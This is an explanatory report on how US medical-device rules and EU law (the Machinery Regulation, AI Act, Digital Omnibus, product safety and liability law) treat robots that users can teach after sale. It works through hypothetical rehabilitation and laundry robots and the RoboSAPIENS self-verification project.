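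Other counts give higher shares. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Subtracting those 28 from the total behind the lower figure would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 together, so the researchers probably counted differently. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, of which 12 referred to a plan (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). The FDA had already cleared one of those 12 plans with an earlier version of the device.

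None of these counts identifies a robot with an authorised plan or a device that adapts to one patient. Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were in radiology, where software usually analyses images. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) lists the three plans authorised that month: software that analyses heart traces, a test for bacteria, and an imaging system. Robot makers have no public example to copy, though a robot with an authorised plan may exist.

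FDA has begun to pay more attention to medical robots and to plans for approving device changes in advance. In September 2026 it announced a workshop on medical robots that work autonomously or under remote control, and in October it published hypothetical examples of such plans for novel devices (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026).

### A hypothetical plan for a rehabilitation robot

Suppose a maker sells a robot that helps adults move an arm after a stroke. A cuff holds the patient's forearm, and motors guide the elbow and shoulder through twelve built-in exercises. A therapist can teach another exercise by moving the cuff by hand, and software then fine-tunes the robot's policy on recordings of those movements. The robot and its figures are invented, and a real maker would need clinical evidence for each limit.

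If the therapist only chose angles and speeds from a menu that FDA had already reviewed, adding an exercise would probably count as ordinary use and require no plan. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *PCCPs* that an FDA official has advised makers to include in a plan only changes that would otherwise need a new application. A lesson that alters the software moving a patient's arm is plausibly such a change.

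The plan could permit any new exercise within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit for every taught exercise |
|---|---|
| Elbow angle | 10° to 120° |
| Height of the upper arm | At most 80° from hanging straight down |
| Speed of each joint | 30° per second |
| Torque at the elbow | 8 N·m |
| Repetitions | 150 a day, all exercises together |

With the cuff 25 cm from the elbow, a torque of 8 N·m pushes on the forearm with 8/0.25, or 32 newtons, a little more than the weight of three litres of water. Many patients will need narrower limits. The therapist therefore measures the patient's comfortable range before the session, and the robot has to stay far enough inside it to stop in time. At 30° per second, an arm that takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes steadily for 0.2 s travels:

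30 × 0.1 + ½ × 30 × 0.2 = 6°

If a patient can comfortably bend the elbow from 20° to 100°, the robot may move it only between 26° and 94°. A separate safety function, which no lesson can alter, enforces the limits on angle, speed and torque.

Before the robot may use a new exercise on a patient, the exercise has to pass every test in this table:

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Simulation with different starting positions, muscle spasms and a limp arm | 3,000 runs within all limits |
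| The real robot with a weighted dummy arm | 20 runs with no more than 6 N·m at the elbow |
| The twelve built-in exercises, repeated in simulation | Every path within 2° of the original version's |
| First session with the patient | Ten repetitions at half speed, with the therapist holding a stop switch |

If none of the 3,000 simulated runs breaks a limit, the chance of breaking one under the simulated conditions is below about one in 1,000 by the rule of 3/n. The runs provide no evidence about spasms stronger than those simulated. If each run lasts a minute, all 3,000 take 50 hours in real time but half an hour at a hundred times that speed, so a therapist could teach the exercise in the morning and try it in the afternoon. Repeating the old exercises matters because fine-tuning can damage skills that the lesson didn't involve, as Garg and colleagues found with other robots.

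The plan would not cover a wrist exercise, because it has no limits or tests for that joint. It also would not cover an elbow exercise at 10 N·m, however strong the patient. Using the robot on children, or at home without a therapist, would change the purpose for which FDA authorised it, and FDA considers most changes of this kind hard to judge in advance. The maker also could not substitute an easier test. In another version of the ventilator example, the plan permits the change, but the maker needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol.

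The tests cannot show that an exercise is good for the patient. Raising the upper arm to 60° is within the limits, but it could injure somebody whose shoulder tendon is healing. The therapist has to recognize this risk because the robot does not detect it. Two exercises that are harmless on their own may also strain the same muscle when the patient does one straight after the other. Eight taught exercises and twelve built-in ones make 190 pairs, so the invented plan caps the day's total repetitions instead of checking every pair.

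FDA might reject such a plan as too broad, because it could read "any exercise within these limits" as an unlimited number of changes rather than one specific change. The guidance suggests guardrails, which supports reading it as one change, but FDA has published no decision on a device that a clinician teaches. The maker of this robot would therefore have good reason to discuss its plan with FDA before applying, as FDA encourages makers to do.

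### RoboSAPIENS: a check inside the robot

A change control plan sets the tests before the sale but doesn't provide the software to run them. RoboSAPIENS, a research project with European Commission funding, is designing robots that check their own changes during operation. The researchers start from a standard design for adaptive software, which monitors the robot, analyses anything unusual, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. They add a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, in which the software verifies that the planned change still meets the safety and performance requirements.

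In one of the project's cases, a robot that takes apart old laptops at the Danish Technological Institute can't loosen a screw. The software compares the robot's sensor readings with past attempts to find the cause, then plans to switch tools or apply force differently. It tests the plan in a simulation, and if the plan passes, the robot carries it out and records the result for later use, possibly by other robots.

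A second program, the trustworthiness checker, sits between the adaptive software and the robot. It enforces basic rules and checks for evidence that the verification took place. This second check is useful because the Legitimate step relies on the software's information about the robot and its surroundings, which may be wrong. The checker also covers experiments that the software runs to learn more. For example, a ship may have to sail in a zigzag to collect data, which is safe only with enough clear water around it.

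The other industrial cases adapt different things:

| Case | What changes | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots on a factory floor | Tasks and routes, for instance when a robot drops out or an emergency exit is blocked | Simulates the new schedule |
| The Norwegian research ship Gunnerus | The model that predicts the ship's motion | Tests whether the new model predicts better |
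| A production line shared by people and robots | The robots' movements when a worker does something unexpected | Simulates the new movements under worst-case conditions |

The project also uses a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, to demonstrate the method on problems such as a partly blocked laser sensor or a floor that drains the battery faster in some places. The researchers described these cases as plans and gave no measurements, so the design does not show how often the Legitimate step would pass a dangerous change or block a harmless one.

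The ship is probably the easiest case to verify. Its owners lengthened it by five metres in 2018, so a model that was accurate for the old hull no longer fits. If a new model predicts where the ship will be in a minute, the ship's instruments can measure its actual position a minute later. Software can score thousands of these predictions without human judgement.

The laptop task is harder to check in simulation, because a simulation contains only what somebody put into it. If it includes the screw and the casing but not the battery beneath them, a plan to press harder may pass the check and then puncture the real battery. Kumar and colleagues' safety filter also depended on a computer model that matched the room.

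If checking a new movement on the production line takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres before the result arrives. The robot has to slow down or stop in the meantime, so the Legitimate step can't replace the protective stop. The step suits changes that can wait, such as a lesson the owner wants to use tomorrow.

### When a lesson is too open-ended

The FDA's plan and the RoboSAPIENS check could work well together. The maker and the regulator would agree on a range of changes and the tests for them, and the robot would run those tests after each lesson. The rule checker in the Robot House did something similar on a small scale by comparing a new rule with the old ones. These approaches work only if people can describe the changes beforehand and software can test them.

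Elbow exercises meet both conditions fairly well, because a few angles and forces describe most of what can go wrong. Household chores are difficult even to describe. "Carrying objects of up to 2 kg" includes towels, but also kitchen knives, hot soup and somebody else's medicine. The maker can exclude these one by one, but only if it thinks of them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes this objection to plans for medical devices, because makers of innovative AI products often can't anticipate the changes they will need. The changes owners make at home would surely be harder to anticipate.

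Testing is the harder problem, because software can check speed and force far more easily than hazards that depend on what a task means, such as bringing somebody the wrong tablets. Suppose the owners of the 10,000 robots considered earlier teach 50,000 tasks, 2% of which are dangerous, and a good automatic test catches 95% of the dangerous ones. The test would still pass 50 of the 1,000 dangerous tasks. If it also wrongly rejected 5% of the safe tasks, 2,450 would fail, and owners would be tempted to try again with small changes. If each attempt at a dangerous task had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of it passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

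FDA's rule on failed tests would help here. A robot could lock a lesson after a failure until someone at the maker had found the cause, and keep a record so that slightly altered versions didn't count as new lessons. The maker would need a sizeable staff to review the 3,400 rejections in this example.

### Extending the idea to household robots

The FDA can't simply apply its system to home robots, because by law it regulates products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body. A robot that only folds towels isn't a medical device, so another organization would have to review the plan for changing it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that the EU's AI Act already allows makers to settle some changes in advance.

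Supporters can argue that a maker has a strong reason to freeze its product if every significant change needs a new assessment. The same paper reports that makers of medical AI often do this. Freezing a home robot would deprive people of useful lessons and might also delay safety improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that plans make regulation more efficient without weakening oversight of patient safety. That seems plausible for updates that the maker tests itself. A published plan would also show buyers, before they paid, what the robot could learn and which tests a lesson had to pass.

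One argument against using this plan for home robots is that a parent teaching a robot to clear the table lacks the training of the therapist in the example and may be cooking at the same time. The therapist knows anatomy, measures the patient's range and holds a stop switch. FDA's requirement to stay within the intended use would also protect people less at home, because "help around the house" excludes almost nothing, while a stroke robot's intended use excludes most of what could go wrong.

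Experience with medical devices is also only modestly encouraging. Most device makers have not used the option of getting changes approved in advance, even though they already employ regulatory specialists and keep detailed quality records. According to Eglovitch, Dabek and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. A company selling cheaper robots to households could find the regulatory work harder to afford.

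The idea is still worth extending to narrow kinds of teaching, such as the cloth handling considered earlier. A plan for a laundry robot might permit new ways of folding any dry cloth under 1 kg, with a fixed limit on force and no movement while a person is within reach. The robot could check each new fold in simulation. Before selling the robot, the maker would have to test how well it recognises things that aren't laundry, including a cat asleep under a towel, at least as thoroughly as it tests the folding.

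## European law on machines that change after sale

Suppose a company starts selling a laundry robot in the European Union in March 2027. The robot has wheels, one arm and a policy that customers can fine-tune by demonstrating a new way to fold. A laser scanner and a conventional safety controller stop the arm when someone comes too close, and customers' demonstrations can't alter either of them. A hotel buys one for its laundry, and a family buys the home version. The two versions are mechanically identical, but EU law treats the two customers quite differently.

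| Law | When it applies | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Is the machine safe by design? |
| AI Act | From 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products | Does a high-risk AI system meet additional requirements? |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Is a consumer product safe where no more specific law covers the risk? |
| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Who pays if a defective product hurts someone? |

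### Assessing lessons that nobody has taught yet

The hotel's robot is machinery, so it falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Before the sale, the maker has to assess the risks, design the robot to remove or reduce them, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. The maker then attaches the CE mark to declare that the robot meets EU requirements.

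The risk assessment must include hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Recital 32, part of the Regulation's explanatory introduction, adds software updates and developments that the maker already expects. The maker of the laundry robot must therefore assess both the folds the robot ships with and the harm that could result from the kinds of lessons it invites users to teach. It need not predict every lesson.

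It must also consider misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a worker in a hurry might well teach the robot to take sheets straight from the hot press, even if the instructions forbid it. The Regulation puts protective measures in order: removing the hazard, then protecting people from what remains, and only then warning them. A warning in the manual is therefore unlikely to be enough if a temperature sensor in the gripper would stop the robot from picking up hot sheets.

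These rules partly answer the objection Eder and colleagues raised, because the law no longer treats the product as finished on the day of sale. But they depend heavily on the word "foreseeable". The maker can foresee most of what might go wrong when a robot handles cloth, but not when it does arbitrary household tasks.

### What a control system may learn

The Machinery Regulation also restricts learning. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including "during the machinery or related product learning phase". Locked safety settings, like those on an industrial arm, are the obvious way to comply.

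In addition, if a machine with self-evolving behaviour can work with some autonomy, its control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine should also tell operators what it is going to do and why.

The Regulation does not limit how broadly a maker may define a task. "Folding dry textiles of up to 1 kg at this table" would greatly restrict what users could teach the robot, while "helping in the laundry" would restrict it very little. Recital 12 describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured surroundings and learn new actions "in this context", which suggests that the legislators intended something closer to the first definition. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, could reasonably object to a home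 robot whose defined task was "chores".

Another sentence in the Regulation requires control systems to prevent any modification of settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, and it does not limit this to safety functions. Read literally, this would require a robot to reject every dangerous lesson if the numbers in its neural network count as settings. Nobody can build such a robot, since many hazards depend on what an object is and who is nearby. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, however, the Regulation only requires the maker to come as close as it can. A standard will probably have to specify how close a taught robot must come.

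### Which records the maker must be able to produce

The Machinery Regulation sets several periods for keeping records that an accident investigator might need:

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale | Five years from the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year from collection |
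| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | At least ten years from the sale or first use |
| Evidence of changes to installed software or its configuration | No period stated |

Suppose the maker updates the safety software on 10 May 2027, a worker teaches the robot a new fold in April 2029, and the robot's arm hits a colleague on 1 June 2029. The log of the update must be kept until 10 May 2032. The safety controller's data from the accident, such as the time at which the scanner detected the colleague, must be kept until 1 June 2030. This second duty applies even though the controller is conventional, because the rest of the robot learns.

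The Regulation covers the lesson itself less well. Fine-tuning changes software, so the robot should keep some evidence that it happened, and the lesson may also count as an "intervention" for the five-year log. But the Regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the demonstrations. After an accident, an investigator might learn that somebody taught the robot on 3 April but be unable to see what they showed it. A maker that wants to be able to explain such an accident would have to store more than the law clearly requires, in records like the incident records discussed for home humanoids.

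### When an independent body has to assess the machine

For most machinery, the maker assesses conformity alone, but for a short list of products it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the job. The list includes vehicle lifts and certain impact tools. The Machinery Regulation also lists safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in.

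The maker can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines one example of the product, and the maker then checks that production matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and supervises the maker's whole quality system. In the third, it verifies each unit separately, which makes sense for a single custom-built machine but not for thousands of robots. If a machine has a built-in system of this kind, the duty covers only that system.

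The laundry robot would probably be exempt from the requirement for outside assessment. Its policy learns but serves no protective measure, so it performs no safety function under the Machinery Regulation. The scanner and safety controller perform safety functions but don't learn. The maker could therefore assess the whole robot itself, with no outside review of the policy, even though the policy moves the arm.

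There is a good argument for this. If the safety controller keeps every movement within acceptable limits, an independent body would learn little by studying how the arm folds towels. The controller is the part that protects people, and engineers know how to assess it. The argument holds for low-speed collisions, but not for a hot sheet, a bottle of bleach or a pair of scissors left in a pillowcase, because limits on distance and speed don't cover those hazards.

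The line between safety functions and other features also gives makers an incentive to understate a feature's role in safety. For example, a language model in the robot might refuse to learn anything involving scissors. If the maker relies on these refusals to reduce a risk, the model arguably performs a safety function, and a notified body may have to examine it. If the maker describes the refusals as a convenience, it may avoid that examination, but it then has to control the risk in some other way. An authority should check whether the risk assessment still depends on a feature that the maker has labelled a convenience.

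### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Suppose the maker replaces the laser scanner with cameras and a neural network that recognises people. The network now performs a safety function. It learned from thousands of pictures during development, but its parameters have not changed since. Whether it needs independent assessment depends on whether it has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation does not define.

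Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the Regulation broadly and counts nearly all machine-learning safety components as self-evolving, including networks frozen before sale. It argues that the Regulation covers what a system can do, regardless of when the system learned to do it. A trained network responds to situations its developers never programmed, and its decisions can be hard to predict even after it stops learning. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and machinery, so it would gain business if authorities agreed.

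The wording better supports the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that keeps changing, and the Regulation refers to a learning phase and to evolution during a machine's lifecycle. Under Recital 55, the rules on third-party assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer learn.

That recital doesn't quite settle the matter, because the same sentence also describes the software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A simple timer matches that description, but a network whose millions of parameters were fitted to photographs arguably does not, since nobody programmed its decisions in the usual sense. Recital 54 also gives reasons for involving a third party, including opacity and dependence on data, that apply to frozen networks as much as to those that keep learning.

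| Part of the robot | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and conventional controller | No machine learning, so this rule doesn't apply | The same |
| Frozen network that detects people and stops the arm | This rule doesn't apply | Notified body |
| Detector that keeps adapting to the hotel's laundry | Notified body | Notified body |
| Taught folding policy without a safety function | This rule doesn't apply | The same |

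Even where this rule doesn't apply, a maker may still need a notified body. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has formally recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. Few of the established harmonised standards were written with neural networks in mind.

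The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation and, according to IBF Solutions, has released draft chapters on the safety requirements that may still change. The guide can influence authorities and notified bodies, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until it does, a cautious maker with a frozen person detector would probably go to a notified body. The folding policy stays off the list on either reading.

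### When a lesson makes the hotel a manufacturer

Under the Machinery Regulation, a customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes over the maker's legal duties. The modification may be physical or digital. It counts as substantial only if it happens after the sale or first use, the maker did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

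The last condition excludes many dangerous lessons. In the following examples, the maker planned only for the folding of dry cloth:

| What the hotel teaches | New or greater risk | What it takes to control the risk | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new way to fold towels | None | Nothing | No |
| Taking hot sheets from the press | Burns | A second scanner connected to the safety controller | Probably |
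| Lifting sacks of wet laundry at full reach | Tipping over | A heavier base | Probably |
| Carrying bottles of bleach | Spills and splashes | A closed crate and goggles | Probably not |

The bleach could injure someone as badly as the hot sheets, but it falls outside the definition because the remedy does not involve changing the safety control system or the robot's stability. The hotel would still have to assess the bleach task under workplace safety law, but the robot would not need a new conformity assessment. The industrial robot standard is stricter, since it treats the task program and the objects handled as part of the application that someone has to validate.

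The condition about the maker's plans also affects who is responsible. A maker that advertises that customers can teach the robot anything will struggle to claim later that it didn't foresee a particular lesson. That lesson would then not be a substantial modification, and the maker would have had to cover its hazards in the original risk assessment. A maker that allows only lessons with cloth has an easier assessment and leaves the hotel with more of the responsibility for other lessons. It must still guard against predictable misuse, so prohibitions in the manual aren't enough.

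If a lesson counts as a substantial modification, the person who carried it out legally becomes the robot's manufacturer. When a hotel employee teaches the robot at work, that person is presumably the hotel. The hotel must then assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. Under Recital 26, it doesn't have to repeat tests on other machines in a production line that the change doesn't affect. Even so, few hotels could document a neural network that another company trained.

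A dealer faces a lower threshold. Importers and distributors become manufacturers if they modify a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected". A dealer who teaches the robot to handle hot sheets before delivering it could therefore take on the maker's duties even if the lesson is not a substantial modification.

A private owner does not become a manufacturer, because the Regulation expressly exempts non-professional users who substantially modify their own machine for their own use. This is sensible, since a family can't be expected to write a declaration of conformity after teaching a robot to fold a duvet cover, but nobody else has to reassess the robot in the family's place. The exemption doesn't cover someone who uses the robot to do other people's washing for money, since that is professional use. It also doesn't clearly cover an owner who teaches a robot in order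 to sell it to a neighbour.

### How the AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its product safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the relevant product law requires a third party to assess that product.

Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Act deals explicitly with systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a person detector might retrain itself on images it has labelled. If it often mistakes somebody crouching behind a basket for laundry, each round of training may strengthen the mistake, because the detector is trained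 on its wrong labels as if they were correct.

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is wider than the Machinery Regulation's because the change doesn't have to call for a new guard.

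The same article exempts changes to a continually learning system that the provider determined at the first assessment. The provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. For the laundry robot's detector, the provider might allow monthly retraining on images from the hotel, provided that each version finds at least as many people in a fixed test set as the original did. Retraining within those terms would need no new assessment. This resembles the US plan for medical devices, but in the EU the ordinary conformity assessment covers the changes and no regulator authorises a separate plan.

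The folding policy would probably not be high-risk, because it fails the second condition. Machinery law doesn't require a third party to assess a machine with such a policy and a conventional safety system. The policy may still count as a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that this term covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI used only for things like convenience or efficiency. A policy that swings an arm beside a worker could well meet that test, and one that carries hot soup surely would.

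The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so the dispute over frozen models may also affect how the AI Act applies. If a frozen person detector isn't self-evolving, the robot may not need a third-party assessment under the Regulation, and the detector may then not be high-risk under the AI Act.

### How the Omnibus moved machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, so the product laws themselves have to impose those requirements. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

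To replace what machinery loses, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and Council. They have to apply by 2 August 2028, the date on which the high-risk rules start for products in Section A. The Omnibus names the articles that these acts must reflect:

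| Rule in the AI Act | Must the new machinery rules reflect it? |
|---|---|
| Risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (Articles 8–15) | Yes |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Yes |
| Keeping automatic logs (Article 19) | Yes |
| Post-market monitoring and reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Yes |
| What happens when another company modifies the system (Article 25) | No |
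| Duties of organisations that use the system (Article 26) | No |
| New assessment after a substantial modification, and the exemption for changes determined in advance (Article 43) | No |

The rule on feedback loops is in Article 15, so it should apply to machinery. Post-market monitoring is probably the most valuable addition for robots that learn, because it would require the maker to collect and analyse data on how its AI system performs in use.

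The rules are less clear on changes determined in advance. The technical documentation under Article 11 of the AI Act includes a description of them, so the new machinery rules may well require one, but the exemption for such changes is in Article 43, which isn't on the list. The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap by excluding changes that the maker foresaw or planned from its definition of substantial modification. But it doesn't specify how precisely the maker must have planned them, whereas the AI Act requires a written description at the first assessment.

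Leaving out Article 25 of the AI Act could hurt a hotel that legally becomes a manufacturer by modifying a robot. Under that article, which the Omnibus strengthened, the original provider generally has to supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing when another company takes over legal responsibility for a modified high-risk system. The Machinery Regulation's chapter on manufacturers' duties doesn't require this help. A hotel that modified a learning safety system might therefore have to show that the system is safe without any right under that Regulation to see how the maker had trained it.

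Critics of the move argue that workers lose protection, and the list supports them on employers' duties. Article 26 would have required employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it seemed dangerous. The new requirements will go into an annex on how makers design and build machines, which is a poor place for duties on employers. EU workplace safety law already requires employers to assess risks and consult staff about new technology, but these older rules are more general, and none deals specifically with an AI system that changes.

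Supporters reply that a machine maker should not have to satisfy two laws about the same hazard. The Omnibus gives overlap between the two regulations as its reason for the move. Complying with both would weigh heavily on small firms, which make up about 98% of companies in the machinery sector according to Recital 27 of the Machinery Regulation. If a maker has already shown that a person detector stops the arm reliably, documenting the same detector again for the second law adds cost and perhaps little safety.

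This argument is fair but somewhat overstated. The AI Act already let companies combine its risk and quality management with what other product laws require, and the Omnibus describes these provisions as ways to reduce the burden. The EU could have made them easier to use and left machinery in Section A. The outcome now depends on how faithfully the Commission carries the requirements over, because it has more freedom when it "reflects" an article than when it copies one. Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning will apply without these additions. The argument may matter little for the hotel's folding policy, because neither arrangement would clearly have made it high-risk.

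### The family's robot

A robot sold for home use may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. Recital 18 gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, which counts as radio equipment. A connected robot that folds clothes looks like a household appliance too. A humanoid that also answers the door and carries bags upstairs is harder to classify, and the Regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

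If the exclusion applies, the rules on defined tasks, learning limits and records protect the hotel's staff but not the family, even though the two robots have identical parts. A maker that sold one model to both customers would struggle to argue that the model was intended for domestic use, so the family might benefit from the stricter rules by accident. A maker with a separate home version has a stronger claim to the exclusion.

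The AI Act probably won't fill the gap. Radio equipment law remains in Section A, but it lets makers assess electrical and mechanical safety themselves. Some radio products need third-party assessment for other reasons, such as their use of the radio spectrum, but under a paragraph the Omnibus added, an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety doesn't count towards classifying a product's AI as high-risk.

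The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks to consumers that more specific EU laws do not cover. Under Article 6, judging whether a product is safe includes considering "the evolving, learning and predictive functions of the product" where the nature of the product requires it. The maker therefore has to analyse what users might teach the robot. It must also keep technical documentation, investigate complaints and report serious accidents to the authorities without undue delay.

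This duty is real but much vaguer than the one that applies to the hotel's robot. The article mentions learning functions but sets no limit on them, no test and no period for keeping lessons. The maker does the analysis alone. The General Product Safety Regulation's own definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that consumers make for their own use, so the family's lesson triggers no new assessment, however dangerous it is.

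An authority can still act if the robot turns out to be unsafe. For instance, it can order a recall if owners across Europe have taught their robots to carry hot irons and several of the robots have started fires. But by then people have already been hurt, so a recall is a poor substitute for a limit on hot objects that the maker could have tested before the sale.

### Who pays when a lesson injures someone

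The new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so two robots of the same model could fall under different rules if they entered the market on either side of that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent.

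Suppose the father of the family teaches the laundry robot to bring mugs of tea on a folded towel, and it scalds a visitor. Under the Directive, a court deciding whether the robot was defective has to consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. According to the Directive's recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

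The maker might reply that the robot was safe when it sold it and that the father created the danger. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. The visitor could answer that the defect did exist then, because a robot that accepts a lesson with open cups and has no limit on tilting was never as safe as people are entitled to expect. The visitor could also argue that the maker can't use this defence when a defect comes from software, updates or substantial modifications within its control. Control includes changes by others that the maker authorises or consents to. A company that sells a teaching function has arguably consented to lessons, though courts have yet to decide how far that consent extends.

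If the robot was defective, the father's poor judgement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from him under national law. If he had scalded himself, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault. A hotel that substantially modifies its robot outside the maker's control may count as the manufacturer, and injured guests could then claim against it.

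In a liability claim, a court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This presumption would make the cleaner's case much easier if the hotel's robot moved outside its defined task and movement space and hit them. The visitor in the family's home may have no such specific rule to rely on.

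An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires logs of safety decisions to be kept for only one year. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses, but it can't disclose what it has lawfully deleted. The Regulation also says that these logs are exclusively for showing an authority that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether an injured person could obtain them. Anyone hurt by a taught robot would be wise to ask the company in writing, within weeks, to keep the logs and the record of what the robot was taught.
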